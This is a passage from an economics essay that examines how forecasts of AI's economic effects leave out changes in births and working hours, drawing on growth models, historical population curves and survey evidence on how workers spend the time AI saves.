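| Exposure measures | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

Saving and capital respond in three of the models, but births don't respond in any of them. Economists have standard equations for investment, and a growth model is hard to run without them. Births, hours and policy take longer to model, and the economists who specialise in them seldom forecast AI's economic effects. The one model in which hours respond comes from researchers who study pensions, where the number of years people work is central.

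The response in a cell marked "responding" can also be limited. In GATE and in Korinek and colleagues' model, a single number sets how demand shifts between tasks, and all output is sold. In Benzell and colleagues' model, households choose their hours, but there is only one product, so they can't spend a higher income on care or restaurants instead of manufactured goods.

### The case for leaving responses out

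Forecasters can defend these omissions reasonably well by arguing that a long trend already reflects people's past responses, that most AI forecasts cover only a few years, and that including a badly measured response adds more error than it removes.

The economists in the survey have a strong argument from long trends. US income per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century. During that time Americans shortened the working week, had fewer children, moved from farms to offices and rewrote their tax laws several times, often because of new technology. A forecaster who extends the trend includes the net effect of these changes without having to measure them. Several of the economists reasoned this way, pointing out that electricity, cars and personal computers each took decades to raise productivity.

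The argument that past trends already include people's responses is much weaker for the models. Korinek and colleagues start from a trend of 2 per cent a year and add the effect of AI to it. The trend reflects past responses, but the addition is calculated from task shares and savings, with the labour force assumed to be the same as it would be without AI. If people gave up a quarter of any gain by working less, the formula for damping feedback would reduce the 8.3 per cent to 6.6 per cent, and the trend would not correct for this. The same is true of Acemoglu's 0.66 per cent, though a quarter of that hardly matters. The Lucas critique applies too, most of all to the extreme scenario, in which GDP grows by 15 per cent in a single year.

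A forecast that ends in 2030 can reasonably ignore births, because a child born in 2027 will be only three by then. New parents may work less in the meantime, but this has little effect on a national total. Other responses are much quicker. People can stop looking for work within a month, and a government can extend unemployment benefits within weeks, as many did in 2020.

Even a small response of this kind could change what a forecast seems to show. The surveyed economists expected participation to fall by 3.5 percentage points by 2030 in the rapid scenario. Suppose AI accounts for half of that fall, or about 2.8 per cent of the labour force, and the people who leave are among the unemployed in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. The unemployment rate would then be about 9.4 per cent instead of 11.9 per cent. None of these people would have found a job, and GDP would be the same because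 they were already producing nothing. Someone comparing the extreme scenario with the official unemployment rate in 2030 would conclude that the scenario had been too pessimistic.

Some of these forecasts also look decades ahead. The Penn Wharton forecast runs to 2075, when everyone under 49 will have been born after 2026, and Benzell and colleagues' forecast runs to 2100. The surveyed economists made forecasts to 2050, when the first children born after the survey will be in their early twenties. Leaving births out of forecasts this long amounts to assuming that AI will have no effect on births.

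The argument about error is the hardest to answer, and Wang and Wong's model supports it well. They added a plausible response, AI's need to learn from workers, and the model's loss of employment ranges from nothing to over 40 per cent as a single input varies within its survey range. A forecaster who had left the response out would have been very little worse off. Keyfitz made the same objection to using causes that are harder to predict than births.

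Even so, a crude allowance is often better than none. It is closer to the truth than zero whenever the real response goes in the same direction and is more than half as large as the allowance. Suppose a forecaster expects people to offset 2 points of a 10-point gain. If they offset 3 points, the allowance cuts the error from 3 points to 1. If they offset only 0.5 points, it raises the error from 0.5 points to 1.5. So economists who are fairly sure of the direction should include a cautious figure. If they don't know the direction, as may be the case with births, zero is a reasonable central estimate, but the range around it should be wider.

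The assumptions a forecaster can safely hold fixed also depend on which result they want to get right. Korinek and colleagues say there is no agreed value for how quickly wages adjust, so they ran the extreme scenario with several. Unemployment among cognitive workers in 2030 is 2.6 per cent if their wages adjust at once and 24 per cent if wages hardly move. The gain in GDP changes much less, from 36.6 to 29.2 per cent. Leaving out the speed of wage adjustment would therefore make a forecast of output only slightly less accurate, but a forecast of unemployment very unreliable. Output does depend heavily on how responsive the supply of capital is. In the same scenario, GDP gains 21 per cent with the least responsive supply they tested and 43 per cent with the most responsive, a difference larger than the entire gain in the substantial scenario.

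## Births, ideas and accelerating growth

None of the AI forecasts in the audit includes an effect of AI on the birth rate. Economists who study growth over thousands of years can't easily leave births out, because in their accounts population and technology helped each other grow for most of history. Some of them think AI could restart that process without an increase in births.

### More people, more ideas

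A larger population has more people who might invent a better plough. The better plough raises output, the extra food keeps more children alive, and the next generation has still more inventors. This amplifying feedback is strong enough to make the growth rate itself rise.

Suppose that technology twice as good supports twice as many people at the same standard of living, and that population always grows to the number that technology can support. The population, *N*, then grows at the same percentage rate as technology. Suppose also that each person has the same small chance each year of improving technology by a given percentage. Technology then grows at a rate *gN*, where *g* is a constant, and so does population:

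increase in *N* per year = *gN* × *N* = *gN*²

Dividing by *N*² shows that 1/*N* falls by the same amount, *g*, every year. Anything that falls by a fixed amount each year reaches zero on some definite date, *T*, and when 1/*N* is zero, *N* is infinite:

*N* = 1/(*g*(*T* − *t*))

This is *hyperbolic growth*. A population of 1 billion, initially growing by 0.5 per cent a year, would reach 2 billion after 100 years, 4 billion after 150, 8 billion after 175 and infinity after 200. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. In exponential growth, the doubling time stays constant and the population never reaches infinity.

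Three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois fitted a curve of this kind to history. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, wrote about communication more than invention. They argued that animals compete for food, so crowding slows their growth, but that people can form coalitions until humanity is in effect a single player in a game against nature. Growth could then rise with numbers. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, and found that this formula missed them by about 7 per cent on average:

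*N* = 179 billion/(2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost exactly the simple hyperbola above. The curve reaches infinite population at 2026.87, in mid-November 2026, and the paper's full title gives the day as Friday the 13th. The uncertainty was plus or minus five and a half years, so the estimate could not identify a particular day. November 13 was von Foerster's birthday, and the population scientist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the choice was a joke.

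Von Foerster and colleagues took the trend seriously, however. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula and the population figures of his day to predict the date to within 300 years, and that Napoleon could have predicted it to within 30. But when they ran the curve backwards, it put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

### What happened by 13 November 2026

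The UN's 2024 projections put the world population at 8.30 billion on 1 July 2026, growing by 0.83 per cent a year, which gives about 8.33 billion on the day. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion for July. The table compares the formula's results with current population estimates for each year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
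| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

For thirty years the formula's forecasts were, if anything, too low. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that its accuracy began to falter only around 1993. But the mechanism behind it had failed long before that. World population growth peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the late 1960s, when the formula implied only 1.7, and then began to fall, while the formula implied that it would keep rising. Because the fast growth of the 1960s had put population ahead of the forecast, the totals stayed close for a quarter of a century, and the forecast was still excellent in 1985.

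Demographers had objected at once. One objection, reported in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), a repost of a report in the journal *Science*, is that a population cannot double in less than the nine months it takes to produce a baby. On a hyperbola, the next doubling always takes half the time left before the curve reaches infinity, so the formula broke this limit from about May 2025, when it gave 120 billion people. The real population never came near this physical limit, and left the curve because people behaved differently.

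Using the data now available, Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, found several phases of growth. From 10,000 to 3000 BCE the population grew exponentially but slowly, taking 2,800 years to multiply by 2.7. It then sped up a little, on a curve that would have reached infinity in the year 3130. Around 1700 it switched to a much steeper curve that would reach infinity in 2030. Yakovenko attributes the switch to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. On these figures, an observer in 1700 who extended the earlier curve would have put doomsday eleven centuries later than the new curve did, and the long agreement between curve and data that impressed von Foerster and colleagues was partly luck.

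Yakovenko dates the departure from the steep curve to about 2000. It seems to have begun earlier, since his constants put the steep curve at 8.5 billion in 2000, well over a third above the real population. To fit the recent figures he rounds off the curve, so that population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. He fitted World Bank data, and FRED's *Population, Total for World* (2026) gives the latest figure in that series as 8.215 billion in mid-2025, up by 75 million in a year. At that pace the world passed his projected peak around September 2025, years before 2030. Neither curve accounts for the decisions that determine population.

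### Richer families, smaller families

The loop works only if higher output leads to more people. For most of history it did, mainly because fewer children and adults died of disease when they were better fed. In the middle of the twentieth century, medicine, sanitation and food production quickly cut deaths across much of the world while birth rates stayed high, producing the fastest population growth on record. The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in the Slashdot repost, calls the doomsday equation a lesson in "the dangers of extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances".

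Then couples had fewer children. Benzell and colleagues give the world fertility rate as 4.98 children per woman in 1960, 3.69 in 1980, 2.73 in 2000 and 2.25 in 2024. The rate fell as incomes rose and schooling spread, and it fell first and furthest in rich places. The loop requires births to rise with output, but the relationship had turned negative. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster hadn't allowed for people choosing smaller families.

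Von Foerster had, in a sense, considered that people might have fewer children, but he thought someone would have to make them. He and his colleagues ended by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold the population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or a little over two children per family. They mentioned legislation and heavy taxes on larger families, and doubted that this would be possible without great difficulty. World fertility has since fallen by slightly more than half, and although China used compulsion, most countries did not.

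### Researchers and shrinking populations

If population growth once drove technology, its end should matter for technology too. The economist Charles Jones, of Stanford University, worked out how in 1995. Earlier growth models implied that a fixed number of researchers could keep technology growing at a fixed rate, and that more researchers would make it grow faster. But the number of researchers in rich countries had risen several times over since the 1950s, and growth had not. Jones concluded that ideas get harder to find as people use up the easier ones. With *A* for the level of technology and *R* for the number of researchers, a simple version is:

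growth rate of *A* = θ*R*/*A*^β

Here θ is a constant, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 3, which is roughly what Jones and his colleagues later estimated for the United States, then each time technology doubles, the next 1 per cent improvement takes eight times as many researchers. For technology to keep growing at a constant rate, *R* must therefore grow β times as fast as *A*. With β at 3, the number of researchers must grow by 3 per cent a year for technology to grow by 1 per cent a year. A country can manage this for a time by moving a larger share of its workers into research, but that share cannot pass 100 per cent, so in the long run growth in technology depends on growth in population.

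In 2022 Jones asked what the same equation implies if the population shrinks. Let the number of researchers fall by a fraction η every year, starting when technology is growing at a rate *g*. Adding up all future improvements gives a finite total:

final technology/present technology = (1 + β*g*/η)^(1/β)

If β is 3, technology is now growing by 1 per cent a year and the number of researchers is falling by 1 per cent a year, the right-hand side is the cube root of 4, or 1.59. Technology would improve by another 59 per cent and then practically stop improving. At today's pace, that improvement would take 46 years. The number of researchers would fall by about 1 per cent a year if fertility stayed at 1.5 births per woman, and fertility in many rich countries is now at or below that level.

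The result is less imminent than it sounds, because world population will probably grow for some decades and countries such as India can still move many more people into research. It also depends on β staying the same, and economists infer β from a period in which people did the research. Still, the result implies that a low birth rate, which short-run forecasters can ignore, limits growth itself.

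### AI workers in place of births

The argument that growth will accelerate again starts from the same equations. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) studied world economic growth over many millennia and found the same acceleration. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, his fitted model gives a 50 per cent chance that world output will be growing by at least 30 per cent a year by 2043. At that rate, output doubles in under three years.

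*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) explains why growth stopped accelerating. For ten thousand years, extra output could increase labour, capital and technology. After fertility fell, extra output no longer produced extra workers, and income per head in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years. AI that could do a worker's job would restore the link between output and labour, because firms could spend extra income on computers without waiting for children to grow up.

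The argument depends first on the claim that people's ideas caused the historical acceleration. The economist Michael Kremer tested this in 1993 with population estimates going back a million years, and found that until a couple of centuries ago, population grew faster when it was larger. That is decent evidence, though the early figures are little more than informed guesses, and the abrupt change of pace that Yakovenko finds around 1700 could be explained by coal as well as by inventors. A commenter on *Modeling the Human Trajectory* called the breakdown of Kremer's relation "the natural fate of models of early growth of anything".

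For the argument to hold, it must also be true that falling births ended the acceleration. Jones's result suggests that something else may have contributed, because ideas were getting harder to find all along. The two explanations are compatible. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* notes that models with diminishing returns to research still give accelerating growth if more output brings more people, and steady growth if population grows at a steady rate. But the harder ideas are to find, the more AI researchers it will take to restart the acceleration, and nobody knows whether β is the same for machines.

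The most important question is probably how much AI must automate for growth to accelerate. Suppose AI takes over research but people still make everything else. If the human workforce is constant, output rises in line with technology, so when technology doubles, a fixed share of output buys twice as many AI researchers. But with β = 3 each improvement is then eight times as hard, so growth falls to a quarter of its former rate. Growth speeds up only if the number of AI researchers rises more than eightfold for each doubling of technology. Cheaper chips and better software could make that happen for a while, since computing has improved much faster than technology in general.

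Suppose that machines make everything, including more machines. If each dollar's worth of machinery produces 30 cents of output a year and owners reinvest a fifth of that, the stock of machinery grows by 6 per cent a year before wear and tear. Doubling what each machine produces raises this to 12 per cent. Growth therefore accelerates with every improvement in technology, even if improvements come slowly. In their literature review, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) similarly conclude that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, while automating research would hasten the rise but might not cause it alone.

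The objection is that having machines do everything is a very demanding condition. If people must still do some tasks, output continues to depend on how many people work and for how long, as in GATE. Physical inputs such as energy and land may also grow more slowly than machinery.

The argument also assumes that people will keep reinvesting the proceeds. In this account, the growth of the workforce depends on savers, and on voters who may or may not want a power station nearby, rather than on parents. Von Foerster and colleagues assumed that richer societies would keep turning output into people, and this argument similarly assumes that they will keep turning it into data centres. How far saving limits this is a question about capital. It can't be settled by extrapolating past growth, because people in the past were not choosing between consumption and artificial workers.

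### How AI might change births

AI could still affect births in the ordinary way, by changing what children cost and what parents can afford. Miyake (2025), in *Algorithm Impact on Fertility and R&D Sector*, derives a compact rule from a model of households that divide their time between work, leisure and children:

number of children = γ*C*/(*E* + ψ*W*)

*C* is what the household consumes, and *E* is the cost of schooling each child. ψ is the share of working time that each child takes up, *W* is what full-time work would pay, and γ is how much parents value children compared with other things. The table applies the rule to an invented household. In it, γ is 0.5, ψ starts at 0.15, and money is in thousands of dollars a year.

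| What AI changes | *C* | *E* | ψ*W* | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 5 | 15 | 2.00 |
| Wages, consumption and school costs all rise by half | 120 | 7.5 | 22.5 | 2.00 |
| Income from shares raises consumption by half | 120 | 5 | 15 | 3.00 |
| Childcare takes a third less time | 80 | 5 | 10 | 2.67 |
| Wages and consumption fall by a fifth | 64 | 5 | 12 | 1.88 |
| Schooling costs twice as much | 80 | 10 | 15 | 1.60 |

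The sizes of these effects are unrealistic because the rule makes births respond in full proportion to consumption, but their directions are useful. Higher wages make children more affordable but also increase the pay a parent gives up to care for them, and in the second row the two effects cancel out. This is one reason why a century of rising pay did not bring larger families. Income that doesn't come from work makes children more affordable without increasing the pay a parent gives up. If AI shifts income from wages to the owners of capital, as in the more extreme scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, births might rise among people who own shares and fall among people who have only their wages. Since most young adults own little, total births could easily fall.

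Miyake concludes that AI will raise births by reducing the time that children take, but this is doubtful. Washing machines and prepared food freed many hours at home, yet American parents spent more time on their children in the 2000s than in the 1960s because they did more with each child. Parents who expect AI to make good jobs scarcer may also spend more money on each child (last row of the table).

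The rule also leaves out uncertainty. A couple who don't know whether their occupations will exist in five years may reasonably wait to have a child, and for those in their late thirties waiting can mean never having one. The French survey on insecure jobs that Keyfitz cited is consistent with this. AI could therefore reduce births well before it reduces employment, if enough people expect job losses.

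*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) models people who work and have children when young, then live on their savings. Each child takes a fixed fraction of the parent's working time. An improvement in AI raises births modestly because it makes households better off. A rise in life expectancy lowers births because people who expect a longer retirement save more and spend less time on children. If AI also improves medicine, the two effects oppose each other. In the model, changes in longevity account for most of the fluctuation in the economy as a whole, while AI mainly affects the return on capital.

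In this model, AI raises births unless it can replace labour much more easily than most estimates suggest. This is only weakly reassuring, because the estimates come from robots and earlier software, and forecasters disagree about whether AI will replace labour more easily than those did.

### Evidence from robots

Industrial robots are the nearest precedent with enough years of data. The economists Massimo Anelli, Osea Giuntella and Luca Stella compared local labour markets in the United States according to how many robots their industries were adopting. To separate the effect of robots from local booms and slumps, they predicted each area's exposure from its existing mix of industries and from robot adoption in the same industries in Europe. In the more exposed areas, men's earnings fell relative to women's, and divorce and cohabitation rose. Married couples had fewer children and unmarried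 women had more, so total births did not clearly change.

Anna Matysiak, Daniela Bellani and Honorata Bogusz did a similar analysis for regions of six European countries, including Germany, Italy and Poland. Robots tended to lower fertility in heavily industrial regions and in those with less educated populations. In prosperous and well-educated regions the effect was weaker or even positive.

Both studies compare places with one another, so they miss any effect robots had on the whole country at once, such as making cars cheaper or raising national income, and may therefore understate births. The pattern is still informative because the response depended on who lost and who gained, as the household rule implies. But it would be a mistake to apply the numbers to AI, because robots mostly displaced men in factories, while AI is more likely to affect offices, where many women of childbearing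 age work. If these women's pay fell, they would give up less income to spend time with children, but the fall would also remove the income and security that many couples now wait for before having them.

Evidence of AI's own effect on births will take longer. Firms' use of AI became common only in the last two or three years, a birth follows the decision to have a child by at least nine months, and American fertility was already falling before AI spread. The national rate was 1.62 births per woman in 2023, a record low, according to Yango. If it falls again in 2027, AI will be only one of many possible causes. Forecasters don't yet have good grounds for predicting whether AI will raise or lower births, let alone by how much, so their range for births should be wide.

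### When births start to matter

Uncertainty about births has little effect on an economic forecast for 2030. In the model of Benzell and colleagues, people start work between the ages of 18 and 21, depending on their region and schooling, so a child born in 2027 joins the workforce between 2045 and 2048. Before then, extra births slightly reduce output. The United States has about 3.6 million births a year. If AI raised that by a tenth, and one parent of each extra baby stayed at home for a year, the labour force of about 170 million would shrink by 0.2 per cent.

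The later gain builds slowly. Suppose that births per woman rise by a tenth in 2027 and stay at that level, that all earlier generations were the same size, and that women have their children at 30. The number of people aged 20 to 64 then changes as follows.

| Year | Share of working ages born in 2027 or later | Change in working-age population |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | none | 0% |
| 2050 | 4 of 45 birth years | +0.9% |
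| 2075 | 29 of 45 | +6.4% |
| 2100 | all | +16% |

The last figure is larger than a tenth because the extra daughters have begun to have children. An equal fall in births would produce a decline of nearly the same shape. A response in births of this size would matter more than AI does in the Penn Wharton forecast, where the gain from AI by 2075 is 3.7 per cent.

Benzell and colleagues show how large such differences become by running a full economic model with the UN's 2017 population projections and again with its 2024 projections, in which births are much lower, especially in China. With the 2024 projections, world population in 2100 is 8.9 per cent smaller and world output is 10 per cent smaller. Growth in output between 2050 and 2100 averages 1.8 per cent a year instead of 2. With the UN's low variant, in which women have half a child fewer than in the main projection, output in 2100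 is a third lower.

Projected output changes much more for individual countries than for the world as a whole. China's output in 2100 is 48 per cent lower in the newer projections than in the older ones, and its share of the world economy drops from 25.6 to 14.9 per cent. US output is 16 per cent higher, largely because the newer projections include more immigrants. Without any further immigration, the US share in 2100 would be 9.2 per cent instead of 14.4. A rich country can respond to a labour shortage more quickly through immigration than through births, because immigration policy can change within one presidential term and immigrants of working age avoid the twenty-year wait for newborns to grow up.

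Nearly all of the 10 per cent difference comes from having fewer people. Output per worker grows by 2.1 per cent a year with either set of projections, and output per head in 2100 differs by little more than one per cent, so the change hardly matters for forecasts of average living standards. But it raises the payroll tax that China needs in 2100 to pay for pensions from 28 to 38 per cent of earnings.

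But output per worker barely changes in the model partly because Benzell and colleagues set the pace of ordinary technical progress in advance for each region, so a smaller population does not produce fewer ideas. Under Jones's equation it would produce fewer. With β at 3, a population a tenth smaller would eventually have technology about 3 per cent less advanced, which raises the loss of output from 10 to 13 per cent. In the low variant the loss would grow from a third to about 42 per cent. Not all of the extra loss would occur by 2100, and much of it would never occur if AI is doing most of the research by then.

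## Hours of work

A change in births takes about twenty years to affect the workforce, but people can drop a shift or retire early within months. Most forecasts of AI's effects still assume that people will work as much with AI as without it. The best-known forecast that people would work less is nearly a century old, and it predicted far too large a drop in hours.

### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

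John Maynard Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, predicted that living standards in the richer countries would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. He distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which people feel because satisfying them makes them feel superior to their neighbours. He thought that relative needs might have no limit, but that people would soon satisfy their absolute needs and then prefer to spend their time on things other than earning. Since most people would still want a little work, he suggested sharing out what remained in "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week".

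Keynes was right about income. Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, puts British output per person in 2011 at just over five times its 1931 level. The United States is on course for an eightfold rise by 2029, according to Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*. But hours fell much less than Keynes expected. British men worked an average of 2,500 hours a year in 1931 and 1,840 in 2011, whereas a fifteen-hour week would come to 780 hours a year. The American full-time week fell from 47 hours in 1930 to just under 39 in 1970 and has hardly changed since.

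Extending the trend would have given a better forecast than Keynes's. The American week had fallen from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930, and another fall of the same proportion would bring it to 32 hours by 2030. Keynes expected the fall to speed up because he thought people's wants would run out.

The working week also leaves out much of the time people gained. Crafts calculates that a 20-year-old British man could expect 4.7 years of retirement in 1931 and 16.4 years in 2011, mostly because men were living longer. Annual holidays grew from about two weeks to nearly six. Over adult life, paid work took up 38.5 per cent of a man's expected waking hours in 1931 and 22.8 per cent in 2011. Crafts estimates that Keynes, given what experts in the 1930s believed about longevity, might have predicted a 53 per cent increase in lifetime hours outside paid work. The actual increase was 58 per cent.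 Some of this time went on housework, which men did more of as their wives took jobs, and leisure alone grew by less than predicted.

Crafts also gives longer retirement as one reason the working week didn't shrink further, since men had to save for it. By the same logic, if AI lengthens people's lives, it could keep them working longer hours in middle age.

### Why higher pay pulls two ways

Suppose a worker earns $20 an hour for 40 hours, or $800 a week, and the wage rises by 30 per cent to $26. An hour off now costs $26 in lost pay instead of $20, which is a reason to work more. Economists call this the *substitution effect*. But the worker could now earn the old $800 in about 31 hours, and being better off is a reason to take more free time, which is called the *income effect*. In theory, either effect can be stronger.

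If hours fall by 0.2 per cent for each one per cent rise in the wage (an elasticity of −0.2), this worker will work 38 hours and earn $987. That is two hours off, compared with nine if the worker took the whole gain as free time. So an elasticity of −0.2 means people take roughly a fifth of a pay rise as free time and the rest as income.

Crafts's figures for British men allow a check on that number. Comparing the fall in hours with the growth of output per person, in logarithms because the changes are large, gives an elasticity of −0.19. Using output per hour, which is a closer guide to wages and grew faster, gives about −0.16. Keynes's numbers imply about −0.36, so he expected a response more than twice as strong as the one that occurred.

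International data give a similar answer. Boppart and Krusell (2020), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, find that hours have fallen by a little under 0.5 per cent a year across countries and over the long run. In the working-paper version of *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, they reckon that this adds up to about a halving over 150 years. They explain it with stable tastes in which the income effect is slightly the stronger of the two. The rule, as Boppart, Krusell and Olsson (2017) write it, is

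hours next year/hours this year = γ^(−ν)

where γ is the growth factor of productivity (1.02 if it grows by 2 per cent) and ν is the strength of the response. A fall of 0.45 per cent a year with productivity growing by 2 per cent gives a ν of about 0.22. An elasticity of −0.2 is therefore a fair summary of the long-run record, though Boppart and Krusell note that the United States since the war has been an exception.

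### Objections to the long-run relation

Friedman's explanation for the American exception is consistent with the income effect. Output per person kept growing after 1973, but most workers' pay did not. The average hourly wage of non-supervisory workers, in 2013 dollars, rose from $12.27 in 1947 to $21.23 in 1973 and was $20.13 in 2013. The working week stopped shrinking at about the time wages stopped growing. On this account, Americans stopped taking more leisure because most of them were no longer getting real pay rises.

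The timing fits well, but not everyone behaved as it implies. In Crafts's time-use figures, highly educated British men did slightly more paid work in 2014 than in 1974, while the least educated did about a tenth less. If rising pay were the main cause of shorter hours, we would expect the highly educated men to have cut their hours more, since they generally earn more.

Gethin and Saez (2026), in *How Much Does the World Work?*, use the largest dataset on working hours, which covers 160 countries and 97 per cent of the world's people. They find no evidence that people aged 20 to 59 work less as their countries grow richer. Americans of that age, including those without jobs, work about 30 hours a week on average, as they did in 1900. Men's hours fell over the century, and women's paid hours rose by about as much.

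Hours did fall among the young and the old. Gethin and Saez attribute this to schools and public pensions, because national income no longer predicts hours at those ages once schooling and pension coverage are taken into account. They consider labour law the most important factor for other adults. NBER's *Variation in Working Hours Across Countries and Over Time* (2025) summarises their work and reports that working hours are about 20 per cent lower in countries with the strictest workplace rules than in countries with none.

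These findings weaken the idea that each worker responds to a pay rise by asking for a shorter week. They are less of a problem for forecasts of total hours, because richer countries can afford more schooling and pensions, so higher income may still have shortened working lives through the choices of voters and governments. As the gap between men's and women's hours closes, a rise in women's paid work can also offset less of a fall in men's hours. But if laws and pensions are the main route from income to hours, the response to AI will depend on when governments act. Hours might fall in one step, with a new retirement age, or not for decades.

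### Why studies of individuals find almost no fall

Economists who compare individuals, or follow them as their wages change, generally find that higher pay leads people to work very slightly more. Comparisons across countries and decades show that people work markedly less as wages rise. Karabarbounis (2026), in *Reconciling Micro Elasticities with the Macro Decline in Labor Supply*, argues that both results are right and that the same preferences can produce them. Studies of individuals hold their other income constant, but when a whole country grows richer, income from capital, such as profits, rents and interest, rises along with wages. This strengthens the income effect, the tendency of people to work less as they become richer.

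A stripped-down household shows how this works. Let it choose its hours, in suitable units, by the rule

*h* = *w*/*c*^1.5

where *w* is the hourly wage and *c* is everything the household spends. Hours rise with the wage and fall as the household gets richer. Suppose that it earns 60 per cent of its income from work and 40 per cent from capital. If its wage rises by 10 per cent and nothing else changes, its hours rise by 0.4 per cent. If its capital income grows in step with its earnings, its hours fall by 1.9 per cent. An economist would measure an elasticity just above zero in the first case and about −0.2 in the second, though the household's tastes are the same in both. The exponent of 1.5 is an invention, chosen to give that result.

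Lottery winners provide an independent check, because a prize makes people richer without changing their wage. Karabarbounis's model predicts how much less people will earn for each extra dollar of other income, and the prediction lies within the range found in studies of lottery winners, which is good support for the size of the income effect. The account is less simple for households that own almost nothing, because their capital income cannot rise, and Karabarbounis builds a version in which households differ in wealth.

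Even so, other influences can outweigh income for decades. In *Why Do Americans No Longer Work So Much More Than Non-Americans?*, Birinci, Karabarbounis and See (2026) test competing explanations for recent changes in hours. They find that hours per person fell in the United States after 2000 mainly because the government extended health benefits for people without jobs. In the other countries they study, people worked more partly because wages rose.

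Karabarbounis's argument implies that −0.2 may be the wrong figure for AI forecasts. It comes from a long period in which wages and capital income rose together, and AI may raise capital income much faster than wages. If capital income rises by half and the wage stays the same, the household in the example cuts its hours by about 15 per cent, while a household with no capital doesn't change its hours. The historical figure would then understate the fall in hours for people who own shares and overstate it for people who don't.

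### What shorter hours do to a forecast

Suppose that AI would raise both hourly wages and national output by 30 per cent if everyone worked the same hours as before. With an elasticity of −0.2, hours fall by about 5 per cent. If workers receive 60 per cent of national income and the amount of capital is fixed, this reduces output by about 3 per cent, so the gain shrinks from 30 per cent to about 26. If workers receive only 45 per cent, the gain is about 27 per cent, because output depends less on hours. The table repeats the calculation for larger gains.

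| Rise in wages and output with hours fixed | Change in hours | Rise in output, 60% labour share | Rise in output, 45% labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −5% | 26% | 27% |
| 100% | −13% | 84% | 88% |
| 300% | −24% | 239% | 253% |

In the first row, people offset 4 of the 30 points. In the feedback formula this makes *k* about 0.15, less than the 0.25 in the earlier illustration. The offset grows if investors also hold back because fewer workers would use their machines. If capital shrank in proportion to hours, the gain would be 23 per cent.

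The wages in the 45 per cent column are higher than they would be if the labour share fell. If output rose by 30 per cent while the labour share dropped from 60 to 45 per cent, hourly pay would fall by 2 or 3 per cent with hours unchanged. Workers would then have no pay rise to take as extra leisure, and might want to work slightly longer hours.

The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues gives a similar result. Cognitive workers' pay is 11.5 per cent lower than without AI, so with an elasticity of hours to pay of −0.2 they would want to work about 2.5 per cent more, while everyone else, earning a third more, would work nearly 6 per cent less. Weighted by employment, total hours fall by less than 1 per cent, so holding hours fixed makes little difference to the output forecast. It matters more for unemployment, because the workers who would want longer hours are in the occupations that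 are losing jobs.

### What workers have done with the time AI saves

Direct evidence on AI and hours comes mostly from people whose pay has not changed much. It shows who gets the time saved when a tool makes a job quicker.

Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in mid-2025 for *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, weighting the sample to represent the national workforce. Just over half had used generative AI for work. The survey asked workers how AI had changed the time each task took, and how much they now produced if their earlier output was 100. Workers who had used AI in the previous week saved an average of 3.8 per cent of their working time, though about half of them saved almost nothing. The average saving across all workers was 1.4 per cent.

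Workers who saved more time did not produce more, and the correlation between time saved and output was only 0.008. Suh and Oh conclude that workers mainly took the gain as leisure at work, such as longer breaks, and found that those who saved time were more satisfied with their jobs even if their output was flat. However, the leisure share of users' time at work rose by only 1.3 percentage points, apparently less than half of the time saved. The survey also relies on workers' own estimates, and few people can accurately recall how long a task took them before they had a chatbot.

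Danish workers gave a different account. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, all in eleven occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including accounting, teaching and software development. Among those who used chatbots, 85 per cent said they put the time saved into other tasks, and fewer than 10 per cent said they took more breaks or leisure.

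Humlum and Vestergaard also checked pay and hours without relying on people's memories. They linked the answers to monthly government records up to December 2024 and compared users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, even among people who used chatbots every day, and could rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent. This is the strongest design of the three, though it can't detect effects that were the same for users and non-users. Recorded hours may also miss the time a teacher spends marking essays at home or an accountant spends reading the news at work.

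American time diaries suggest that people in jobs more exposed to AI work longer hours. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses a government survey from 2004 to 2023, in which about 124,000 people each accounted for one day in 15-minute blocks. The researchers measured each occupation's exposure by having a language model compare its tasks with the text of important AI patents. After ChatGPT appeared, weekly hours in an occupation at the 75th percentile of exposure rose by 3.75 relative to those in an occupation at the 25th. Over the whole period, the difference was 2.25 hours, or about half that when they compared each occupation with itself over time. People in exposed jobs cut back on socialising, relaxing and travel more than on screen time.

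Jiang and colleagues offer three reasons. AI makes an hour of work worth more, it helps employers monitor staff, and workers with little bargaining power can't turn higher productivity into pay or free time. The third reason implies a weak income effect, and in their data hours did rise most where a few employers dominate hiring.

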